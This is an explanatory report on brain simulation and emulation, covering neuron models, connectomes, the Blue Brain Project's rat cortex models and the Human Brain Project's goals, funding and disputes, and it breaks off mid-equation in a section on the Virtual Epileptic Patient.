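# Whether brain simulation has advanced toward human-level machine intelligence since the early 2010s

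## What brain simulation is and how its progress can be judged

Brain simulation means building and running computer models of nervous tissue, from a single nerve cell to an entire brain. Most of these models consist of equations for individual cells and the connections between them, which a computer solves in small steps of time. Neuroscientists build them to test explanations of how circuits work, and some hope to eventually test treatments on them. Others see brain simulation as a path to machine intelligence, because they expect that a complete enough copy of a human brain would think as a human does, even if nobody understood why. Brain simulation attracted large sums in the 2010s. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

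The field has no agreed test of success, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A model's size doesn't determine how accurate it is, and neither size nor accuracy makes it intelligent.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives input mainly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends output along a thin fibre called the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is typically at around −70 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. When input pushes that voltage past a threshold, most neurons fire a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. Synapses grow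 stronger or weaker with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity and regard as the basis of most learning. In neuromodulation, slower chemical signals, such as dopamine or small proteins called peptides, change how whole circuits respond.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting map shows the wiring in great detail but very little about the neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels (the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave a cell) that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. Even with a perfect connectome, a modeller would still have to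 infer many of these properties or fit them to other data.

Brains differ enormously in size. The table gives approximate counts for the four animals most relevant here. The counts come from the 2025 survey, its later web edition (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*) and Schons's guide.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 6,200 |
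| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 million per cubic millimetre |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. The range for human synapses is wide because nobody has counted them across the whole brain. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has a better estimate of 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%.

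### How a model neuron works

Large simulations mostly use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no spatial shape and a single voltage stands for the whole cell. One equation governs that voltage:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

and one rule goes with it: when u reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes and u returns to a reset value.

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane and du/dt is the rate at which it changes. The resting voltage, u_rest, is the value u settles at without input. I(t) is the current flowing into the cell at time t, and R, the membrane's resistance, converts that current into a voltage. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls u back toward rest more strongly the further u has risen above it. The second term adds the input. The time constant τ equals the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacity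 to store charge, and it sets how quickly the cell responds to input and how quickly the effect of that input fades.

In this example, a neuron rests and resets at −70 mV, fires at −50 mV and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. It receives a steady current for which R · I is 30 mV. At the start there is no leak, so the voltage rises by 0.1/20 × 30 = 0.15 mV in the first 0.1 milliseconds. At −55 mV the leak cancels half the input, so a step of the same length adds only 0.075 mV. The exact solution is u(t) = −70 + 30 × (1 − e^(−t/20)), which reaches −50 mV when e^(−t/20) equals 1/3, after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. The neuron then spikes, resets to −70 mV and starts again, firing about 45 times a second. With half the current, the voltage levels off at −55 mV, below the threshold, so the neuron never fires.

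In a network, I(t) comes largely from other neurons. Each spike adds a brief pulse of current, positive or negative, to every cell that the spiking neuron contacts, and the size of the pulse is the weight of that synapse. The computer repeats the calculation for every neuron, typically every tenth of a millisecond. This takes little computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. But the basic model is so simple that it cannot produce bursts of spikes or a threshold that shifts with circumstances, both of which real neurons show.

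A point neuron also has no dendrites. A multi-compartment model includes them by dividing the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, with current flowing between neighbours. The effect of an input then depends on where it lands. Two signals that arrive together on one branch may set off a local spike there, while the same signals on separate branches have little effect, so a single cell can detect coincidences that a point neuron would miss. Some models use thousands of segments. Two to five may be enough for many purposes, though nobody has established how much of this detail a working brain model needs. Equations that track ion channels take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, even for an undivided cell.

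### Simulation and emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew a distinction that much of the later literature relies on. In their terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator runs old software by reproducing the workings of the machine it was written for.

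A footnote gives the strict definitions. A system has a state x that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is a function of that state. A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same output, within a tolerance, for the same inputs from nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. No model of a brain could meet these definitions literally, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, since a brain does not repeat itself exactly either.

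Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn to reproduce the diarist's style and views, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far less information than the brain behind it, so many different inner states are consistent with the same text. This is a thought experiment, not an empirical finding, but it illustrates the difference between sounding like a person and working like one. It also implies, awkwardly for the definitions, that a model that fails on new questions is a simulation of the diarist only within the range of what the diary covers. Schons goes as far as to call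 large language models "widely successful brain simulation models".

Many neuroscientists use "brain simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of nervous tissue or of a brain's activity, including emulations. From here on, this report uses the term in that sense, except when it contrasts simulation with emulation.

The definition of emulation depends on the level of detail being modelled. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules, with networks of spiking point neurons at the fourth. Their argument depends on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, a model can replace the finer detail with a simple summary. Computers have this property, since one can reproduce what a program does without modelling the electrons in the chip. It is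 unknown whether brains have it, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if they don't. In an informal poll at the workshop behind their report, most participants expected the required level to be between the fourth and the sixth. Compared with the fourth, the sixth also includes ion channels, membrane currents and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell.

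### What counts as a minimal emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues try to fix a lower bound. A "minimal brain emulation", as the web edition spells it out, must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons,
- take its connections from an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- include a diversity of cell types,
- use point neurons or something more detailed, and
- run at the timescale of neuronal spiking.

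A model that meets all five criteria is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the living brain has to be measured separately. Under these criteria, a model can use integrate-and-fire neurons and doesn't need plasticity, neuromodulation or a body. Schons has his own stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds multi-compartment neurons, the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. He says no existing model is fully accurate biologically.

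"Whole brain" also needs a threshold, and the two editions set different ones. The 2025 version requires 90% of the brain's neurons, while the newer web edition requires 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A well-known model of the fruit fly contains a little over 127,000 of the animal's roughly 140,000 neurons, or about 91%, so it counts as a whole brain only under the 2025 definition. This report uses the 90% threshold.

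### Three yardsticks

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as people do them. The machine need not work like a brain, but a sufficiently good emulation of a human brain should qualify. Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation and place such an outcome high among them. The lower levels are a parts list, a complete scan, and a model that shows generic brain-like activity such as sleep rhythms. The next level is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, followed by one that retains a particular person's memories and skills. Near the top is an emulation that could do all the tasks of some normally human job, but they set this criterion aside as hard to pin down. A single job would also involve only part of the range of tasks that human-level machine intelligence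 requires.

Progress up that ladder could come in size, in biological accuracy or in cognitive performance, and these have to be measured separately.

Size is the number of neurons and synapses in a model, and the share of the animal's brain that they represent. It is the easiest measure to report and to raise. A modeller without a connectome can assign connections at random, according to statistical rules, and keep adding neurons until the computer runs out of memory. Even an accurate count can mislead, because a model could include four-fifths of the human brain's neurons without including any of the cerebral cortex. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, and only 16 billion are in the cortex.

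Biological accuracy depends partly on whether a model includes measured wiring, realistic cells, plasticity and neuromodulation. It also depends on whether the model's activity matches recordings from living animals, including recordings made while an experimenter switches chosen neurons on or off. Matching passive recordings alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because different parameter settings can produce much the same output. The ZAPBench benchmark provides ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores forecasts of the next thirty seconds. Schons reports that the first methods its developers tried included time-series models and video prediction. Such methods can forecast activity without containing the fish's wiring, so a good score would not by itself show that the fish's brain had been emulated.

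Cognitive performance is the model's ability to recognise, remember, plan and learn new tasks. In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test" for animal models. A virtual animal passes if it responds to new surroundings, threats and learning problems indistinguishably from a real animal, regardless of how it works internally. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the test as more a proposal than a working benchmark.

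A finished human emulation would match the human brain in scale, accuracy and intelligence, but a lesser simulation can do well on one of these and poorly on the others. Eighty-six billion model neurons with invented connections would match a human brain in number and in little else. An accurate simulation need not be intelligent either. A perfect emulation of the roundworm would do only what a roundworm does, and a perfect copy of a cubic millimetre of cortex, cut off from eyes, muscles and the rest of the brain, would have no task to perform. Even a complete human wiring diagram would not be enough for human-level intelligence if its synapses never changed. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of their estimate of the computing power needed to run a human brain, and they note that emulations built that way could not form new memories. Such an emulation might satisfy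 the minimal criteria and still be unable to learn a stranger's name. Language models, by contrast, perform well on many cognitive tasks but bear almost no resemblance to brain tissue.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored published models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions in their survey, and no model did well on all ten. The authors work in the field and want it to grow; they write in the preface that they hope to attract new talent. One of the five, Philip Shiu, built a model of the fly brain and holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that pursues brain emulation. Another, Anton Arkhipov, has led the development of mouse brain models at the Allen Institute in Seattle. These interests are little reason to doubt their neuron counts or their account of what existing models omit, which is often unflattering to the field, but they are a reason for more caution about their judgements of how promising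 the work is and how soon it might succeed.

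## The Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project was an attempt to rebuild brain tissue in a computer, cell by cell, from laboratory measurements. The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched it in 2005 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), in collaboration with IBM and with funding from the Swiss government. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* (2024), his founding idea was that modellers could start on a whole brain without knowing all of its wiring. The project first aimed to model only a neocortical column, a millimetre-sized cylinder of cortex with some tens of thousands of neurons, which some neuroscientists regard as the cortex's basic working unit.

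### The ten-year claim

Markram made his best-known promise in July 2009, around his appearance at the TED Global conference in Oxford. "It is not impossible to build a human brain," he said, "and we can do it in 10 years." Fildes (2009), *10-year countdown on a working artificial brain*, reported the claim for the BBC on 22 July, and Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes the same sentence. In the BBC text, reprinted by Innovation Toronto, Markram adds that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk. He may have been joking about the hologram, but Fildes described the goal as a "detailed, functional artificial human brain", and the ten years ended in July 2019.

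By 2013, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, Markram had been saying for years that he could simulate the human brain within a decade, and many neuroscientists objected loudly. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his next venture, the Human Brain Project, for one of two very large research grants. Two of the project's scientists later stressed how much it differed from Blue Brain: Destexhe (2021) in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, and Jirsa (2021) in *Say What Was Not Said*. Jirsa attributes the ten-year vision to Blue Brain.

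### How the team built the 2015 model

Six years after the Oxford talk, Blue Brain published its main scientific result, a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses (Markram, Muller et al., 2015, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*). It represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of the part of a two-week-old rat's cortex that handles touch from the hind limb. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons as the model.

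The team had no connectome of this tissue, so it inferred the wiring from the shapes and positions of the cells. It began by recording and labelling more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 were stained well enough for experts to classify by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. From this work and earlier literature, the team identified 55 shape types.

The team next needed a cell count. Published densities ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, all too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team counted again and found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre, or roughly 31,500 neurons in 0.29 cubic millimetres. About 87% were excitatory, meaning that they make other cells more likely to fire, and the other 13% were inhibitory.

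A program then placed cell bodies in the virtual tissue, layer by layer, and gave each one a shape picked at random from the 8% that best suited its depth in the cortex. The shapes came from traced cells. Slicing a brain cuts off many branches, so the team had first used an algorithm to regrow the missing parts. The team had also copied each cell with small random changes to the angles and lengths of its branches.

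The neurons are multi-compartment models with up to 13 kinds of ion channel. The team used an optimisation algorithm to search for the density of each channel that would make a model cell respond to injected current as real cells had in the laboratory, with spikes of the right height, width and frequency. It then tested the fitted cells on stimuli not used in the fitting and kept the roughly 40% whose responses fell within the range of the recordings.

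For the wiring, the program looked for every place where one neuron's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. It found about 638 million such places, far more than the tissue could hold. The team pruned them in three stages:

1. It deleted some of the contacts at random.
2. It deleted connections that consisted of too few contacts, because connected neurons in real cortex usually share several synapses.
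3. It deleted further connections at random until the spacing of synapses along each axon, and the share of neuron pairs that were connected, agreed with experiments.

About one contact in 17 survived. The surviving synapses link some 8 million pairs of neurons, with an average of 4.5 synapses per pair.

The model also needed synapse strengths, but nobody had measured them for the vast majority of its 1,941 kinds of connection between shape types. The team filled the gaps with averages for broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells. The measured values made the model's responses too weak, so the team roughly tripled them for excitatory synapses and doubled them for inhibitory ones, attributing the discrepancy to a known source of error in the original recordings. It then checked ten kinds of connection that it had not used in this adjustment. The correlation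 between model and laboratory responses was 0.6, a respectable match that left much of the variation unexplained.

Finally, the model lacked most of its input. Markram and colleagues estimated that only 20% of the synapses in the volume come from neurons inside it. To make up for the missing input, they injected a steady current into each cell body. For experiments on touch, they added model fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex.

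The work needed a supercomputer. The project used an IBM Blue Gene/L until 2009, then two later Blue Gene systems. By 2015 it had Blue Brain IV, which was built around a four-rack Blue Gene/Q at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and ranked 100th among the world's supercomputers that June.

### What the 2015 model reproduced

The best evidence for the model is a prediction about calcium that an experiment later confirmed. Calcium in the fluid around neurons affects how readily synapses release neurotransmitter, and experiments on brain slices typically use about twice the concentration found in a living brain. At the slice concentration, the simulated neurons fired together in bursts about once a second, much as neurons in real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium to the level of a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly and at different times.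 The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change.

The team also tried to reproduce findings from living animals without adjusting the model's cells or synapses to fit them, a policy it called "zero tweak". After a simulated flick of a whisker, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells generally fired first, as in real rats, though too few cells reduced their firing. Excitatory and inhibitory inputs to each neuron rose and fell together and largely cancelled out. Groups of three neurons fired in precisely timed sequences that recurred more often than expected by chance. As in recordings, some neurons followed the activity of the whole population and others fired more independently, although somewhat too many neurons in the model followed the population.

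Markram and colleagues call these matches qualitative. They ran all of these tests close to the calcium level at which bursting gives way to irregular firing, between about 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, and they report that the effects appear only near that level. The timed sequences vanished at 1.0 millimolar, which is within the 0.9 to 1.1 range they cite for living animals. So the claim to have avoided tuning holds for the parts of the model, but less clearly for the calcium level at which the team ran it. The model also failed to produce the slow alternation between active and silent periods that occurs in living cortex.

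### A model 140 times larger

The ten years ended in July 2019. A year later, *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* still used the 2015 circuit of 31,346 neurons, run on a newer machine, an HPE SGI 8600. The paper also describes the circuit's connections as derived by an algorithm.

A much larger model followed, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, 9.1 billion of them local and 4.1 billion over longer distances. It covers all of the rat's primary touch cortex except the part devoted to the whiskers. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons as the model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's structure, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026)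 describes its electrical behaviour.

The method is largely the same and still depends on scarce data. The shapes of all 4.2 million model neurons come from 1,017 traced cells, an average of more than 4,000 model neurons per traced cell. Where the team lacked measurements, it used mouse data for the rat, adult data for the two-week-old animal, and data from the hind-limb and whisker areas for all eight subregions.

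The first simulations produced no activity because the model lacked the excitatory input that this cortex would receive from the rest of the brain. Isbister and colleagues estimate that the missing synapses outnumber those in the full model by about two to one. To replace them, they gave every cell an input that fluctuates randomly around a set average. When they used the same average for all cells, some populations fell silent while others fired heavily, or the whole network burst at once. They then wrote an algorithm that adjusted the input to nine populations, defined by layer and by whether the cells are excitatory or inhibitory, until the populations fired at the right rates relative to one another. Ten free parameters control this input, nine for its strength and one for its noisiness.

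Ten is a small number for a model this size, which limits overfitting. The team also guarded against it by never changing a value fitted at one level, such as the strength of a synapse, to improve the behaviour of the network. The amount of input each population needed correlated strongly with the estimated number of synapses it was missing, as it should if the input stands in for them. But the algorithm was designed to match recorded firing rates, so the model's agreement with those rates is not evidence that it is right.

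The team recreated five published experiments. They calibrated the model using two that measured responses to whisker movement, one in anaesthetised animals and one in awake animals that touched objects with their whiskers. They then tested the calibrated model against the other three, which examined how signals pass from the cortex's fourth layer to the layers above it, how neurons represent visual contrast, and how different inhibitory cells encode information. These three are the better test, though the model matches the experiments loosely in places. The model contains neither visual cortex nor the whisker area, so Isbister and colleagues treat the whisker responses as a check on general trends. They ran the whisker simulations on seven columns of the model, which contain about 210,000 neurons.

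### The criticism of inferred wiring

In *How Blue is the Sky?*, Frégnac (2021) argues that Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project took advantage of hype to win more than €1 billion, in what he calls an "economy of promises". A more technical objection is that the connections in Blue Brain's models have realistic statistics but don't match those of any actual rat.

In *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, which isn't a reply to Frégnac, the Blue Brain Project concedes that its tissue models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain" and says they instead capture average information about neurons and their connections. Markram and colleagues had already explained this approach in 2015. They doubted that experimental mapping alone could supply enough data, and they called their predicted connections a first draft whose failures would show which rules were wrong.

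Some evidence supports the draft model. It implied 184 million synapses in its volume, including those from outside inputs, and a separate electron microscope study by the same team gave 182 million. But the model's total depends on how much dendrite it contains and how densely the team assumed synapses were packed along it, so this close agreement can't show whether the right neurons are connected. A comparison with an electron microscope study by Kasthuri and colleagues is more relevant. That study found more synapses per connected pair of neurons than proximity alone would predict, and the same analysis of the model gave a similar result.

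The team also built 42 versions of the circuit with different random choices, and all of them showed the same shift between synchronised and irregular firing. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of connections, which is reassuring if the aim is to explain how a typical patch of cortex behaves. But emulating a specific animal's brain also requires the strengths and patterns of its own synapses, which hold most of what it has learned, and a method that draws connections from averages cannot recover them.

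Even the averages were incomplete, because inhibitory neurons connect more selectively than proximity implies. Researchers found this in MICrONS, a detailed electron microscope map of a piece of mouse cortex. Some inhibitory neurons connect mostly around a target's cell body, while others mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of their model with these preferences. Its inhibitory cells received more inhibition and needed more outside input to reach realistic firing rates. Responses to stimuli grew stronger in the upper layers' excitatory cells and weaker in the deeper ones. These changes partly support the critics, since the original rules had missed features of the wiring that affect what the circuit does. They also support the project's view that a draft can be corrected as measurements arrive. Neither version takes its connections from an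 accurate connectome, which Zanichelli and colleagues require of an emulation.

### Learning and tasks

Neither the 2015 model nor its larger successor, as their main papers describe them, learned or performed a task. In both models, synapses briefly strengthen or weaken during a run of spikes, but the 2015 model leaves out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and non-neuronal cells. Isbister and colleagues cite a separate study of plasticity in the larger model, but their own experiments concern how the circuit responds to stimuli.

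In the experiment closest to a cognitive test, Markram and colleagues stimulated the 2015 model through bundles of thalamic fibres at two locations and checked whether single neurons in the fifth layer responded differently to each. Many did when the locations were at least 150 micrometres apart, and a few did at 50. The responses differed mostly in when the neurons first fired, and less in how often. How well neurons distinguished the locations varied considerably between circuits built from different animals' data. The researchers compared the responses themselves; the model had no body and no later stage of processing that could use the difference to make a choice. The experiment therefore measured information in the circuit's activity, which falls short of perception or decision.

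### How the project ended

The Blue Brain Project ran until the end of 2024 and declared its mission complete. By then the mission was to develop the algorithms for building digital copies of brain tissue, and the final products included a reference model of the mouse brain. They also included models of some parts of the human brain, but no longer the whole human brain that Markram had planned.

The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled, more than 280 papers and preprints, and over 350 employees since 2005. Seventy million is about the number of neurons in a whole mouse brain, but that total doesn't establish that a whole mouse brain ran as one simulation and matched recordings. The project describes its mouse models as detailed for most regions and simplified for less well-known ones. The two 2026 papers on the large cortical model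 concern a region of the rat's cortex.

The software and models have outlasted the project. At a neuroscience conference in October 2024, the team previewed the Blue Brain Open Platform, which, according to EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024), brings together its tools, data and algorithms. The team also published its model-building code and released large models of rat cortex and of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (October 2025), researchers used the seven-column portion of the cortical model to study the electrical signal that a whisker flick produces. They ran the model with both the original wiring and the version corrected from the mouse map.

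## The Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European programme to build computing tools for studying the brain, including tools for simulating it. Henry Markram initially led it from EPFL, where he also ran Blue Brain. More than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part and produced over 3,000 publications. Supporters and critics still dispute whether the project succeeded, largely because they disagree about what it set out to do.

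### What the project promised

In their proposal of October 2010, the founders of the Human Brain Project gave its main goal as "to pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". They aimed to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating a human brain down to its molecules, but didn't promise to finish such a simulation. They planned a series of models, from rat and mouse through cat and monkey to human, and wanted supercomputers at least a thousand times as powerful as the largest of the day. Eventually they would connect the models to robots and compare the robots' memory, behaviour and intelligence with those of animals and people. They expected the resulting technologies to include "genuine intelligence for robots".

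Markram made a bolder prediction in June 2012, writing in Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* that a human brain might run in simulation for the first time "by the end of this decade". This depended on funding and on exascale computers, which perform a quintillion operations a second and which he expected around 2020. Critics had objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed, but said he would predict most of the connections from biological rules, as Blue Brain was doing for the rat. He wrote that the decisive test would be to give the virtual brain a virtual body in a realistic virtual environment. Only then could researchers teach it skills and judge whether it was intelligent.

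The official texts that followed varied in ambition. In the first phase's grant text, reproduced on the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Human Brain Project* page, the partners aimed to understand the brain and its diseases and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". This is a looser sense of emulation than Sandberg and Bostrom's, since a machine could match the brain's capabilities without copying its inner workings. In EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* (January 2013), the goal was to "reconstruct the brain, piece by piece, in supercomputer-based models and simulations". By the launch in October, the Human Brain Project (2013) wanted to "develop methods that will enable a deep understanding of how the human brain operates". Its next milestone was to have six computing platforms, including one for brain simulation, ready in 2016.

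News reports tended to present this preparatory work as a finished product. *Europe gives 2bn euros to science* (2013), a news item from the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies, said the project would try to build "a computer-based copy of a human brain". *Human brain and graphene win FET*, from Horizon 2020 Projects, said it hoped to simulate all possible patterns of human brain activity. The launch release contains neither claim. The reports went beyond the project's formal commitments, but not far beyond what its director, Markram, was saying. He gave the ten-year deadline himself, saying during the project's first year that it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Scientific American's reprint of an August 2023 Nature article.

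### The €1 billion budget

The European Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013) announced that the project and a rival proposal on graphene would each receive one billion euros. The Commission planned to pay only part of this. *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, by the neuroscientists Frégnac and Laurent (2014), put the Commission's share at about €430 million. Scientists who wanted to join would have to raise the rest, which Frégnac and Laurent called "entirely hypothetical", from national agencies, regional governments and private funds, and the project's management would then decide whether to accept them.

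They were right to doubt it, as the project received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to the Scientific American reprint. *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the project's final report, also describes the €607 million as including partner contributions. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, by the Commission's expert panel (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), calls the whole sum EU funding, which appears to be a mistake.

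On these figures the EU paid two-thirds of the total, close to the €430 million expected of it. Other sources contributed about €200 million, well under half of what the plan required. Research Professional News had already reported in March 2015 that national agencies' reluctance to become partners was adding to the project's financial trouble.

### The open letter and the change of leadership

In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the project's executive committee cut a large part of the cognitive neuroscience from the plan for the next phase, which removed 18 laboratories. On 7 July, 154 European neuroscientists protested in an open letter to the Commission, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The letter had more than 750 signatures by September and eventually more than 800.

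*Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) argued that the project's approach was so narrow that it risked missing its goals, and criticised its governance and lack of openness. It called for a rigorous review and, if that failed to fix the problems, for the money to go to broader neuroscience, preferably as grants to individual investigators. If the Commission could not adopt these recommendations, the signatories would not apply for partnering projects, through which the management hoped to raise the other half of the project's budget.

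Frégnac and Laurent made a more detailed scientific case against the project, arguing that large simulations make little sense unless data constrain them and researchers use them to test precise hypotheses. The project had no detailed connectome to guide its simulations and, they said, no biological hypotheses to test with them. Its plans looked to them like a costly expansion of Blue Brain.

Supporters pointed out that biologists had also criticised the Human Genome Project at first, and that the project had proved them wrong. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and faced mostly technical obstacles. This is a good answer, because scientists can agree on when they have sequenced a genome but had no agreed standard for a finished brain simulation.

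Many of the signatories had a stake in the outcome, since they ran laboratories that could have competed for the redirected money. Markram later said that the quarrel was partly about funding and that some neuroscientists weren't ready to unite behind a single vision. The project's members said they were saddened by the letter but recognised important concerns in it, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*.

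Outside reviewers largely supported the critics. In early March 2015, a Commission panel told the project to set out its goals realistically and "avoid at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", The Scientist's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reported. The project had also set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany chaired it, according to slides that the Human Brain Project (2015) prepared for its funders. All but two members agreed with the critics almost point by point, Scientific American reported in 2015.

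The mediators advised the project to choose a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, and to open part of the budget to outside groups. They also criticized the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, especially Markram, and wanted the directors to divide the planned brain simulation into smaller parts, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015).

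The board had already voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015) reported, and a larger board took over. Later that year Markram stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead. Senior management changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

### Atlases, software and EBRAINS

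The reorganised project combined Markram's approach, which builds upward from cells, with research that starts from behaviour and works down. It also devoted more of its effort to tools for other scientists. Its six platforms opened in 2016 as largely separate services, and over the following years the project merged them into EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and software with access to supercomputers. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists establishing EBRAINS and providing an atlas of the human brain as the first two objectives of the final phase. The third is to increase the capacity for modelling activity across the brain's network, a much less ambitious goal than simulating every neuron.

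The atlas is probably the project's most substantial contribution to anatomy. To make it, researchers cut post-mortem brains into sections 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, photographed the sections, and drew borders between areas based on how the cells were arranged. The atlas combines several people's brains, so it gives the probability that a given point belongs to a given area. It contains more than 200 such maps, and researchers used it to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. It also includes BigBrain, a three-dimensional reconstruction of one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution, and data on fibre bundles from scans of 78 healthy people. The atlas is not a connectome, because its sections are hundreds of times thicker than those used to trace synapses, and scans of living people show bundles of fibres, not the contacts between individual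 neurons.

EBRAINS offers more than 1,000 datasets, 225 research software applications and 250 models. By September 2023 it had 8,475 returning users from 1,491 institutions. In March 2023 the Commission turned down an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the call in June. A successor project with €38 million in funding started in January 2024, to run until 2026.

The simulation programs work at several levels of detail, from molecules to the whole brain. One of them, The Virtual Brain, represents the brain as a network of regions and calculates the average activity of each. Researchers can couple it to NEST, a program for networks of spiking neurons, to study one circuit cell by cell while simulating the rest of the brain as regional averages, which takes less computation. They also used The Virtual Brain to compare waking and anaesthetised brain activity in mice,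 monkeys and humans. The species differed in how closely their brain regions were synchronised, and the researchers traced this to the time signals need to travel through brains of different sizes.

Cell-level models covered much smaller volumes. One group wrote software that builds a full-scale layout of a brain region from microscope images, and used it to map CA1, a part of the hippocampus. The layout has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. A human brain has about 17,000 times as many neurons. The project also developed two neuromorphic computer systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and opened them to outside researchers.

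### The virtual epileptic patient

The best-known medical application is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a digital twin intended to help surgeons find where a person's seizures begin. Some people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs but can benefit from surgery to remove the tissue that causes their seizures. The surgery often fails if the surgeon misidentifies that tissue.

The model starts from the patient's own scans. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the brain's anatomy, which software divides into regions. Diffusion MRI, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gives an estimate of how strongly each pair of regions is connected. Each region then gets a few equations for the average activity of its neurons. In outline, for region i,

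dx_i/dt = f(x_i, h_i) + G · Σ_j w_ij · g(x_i, x_j)

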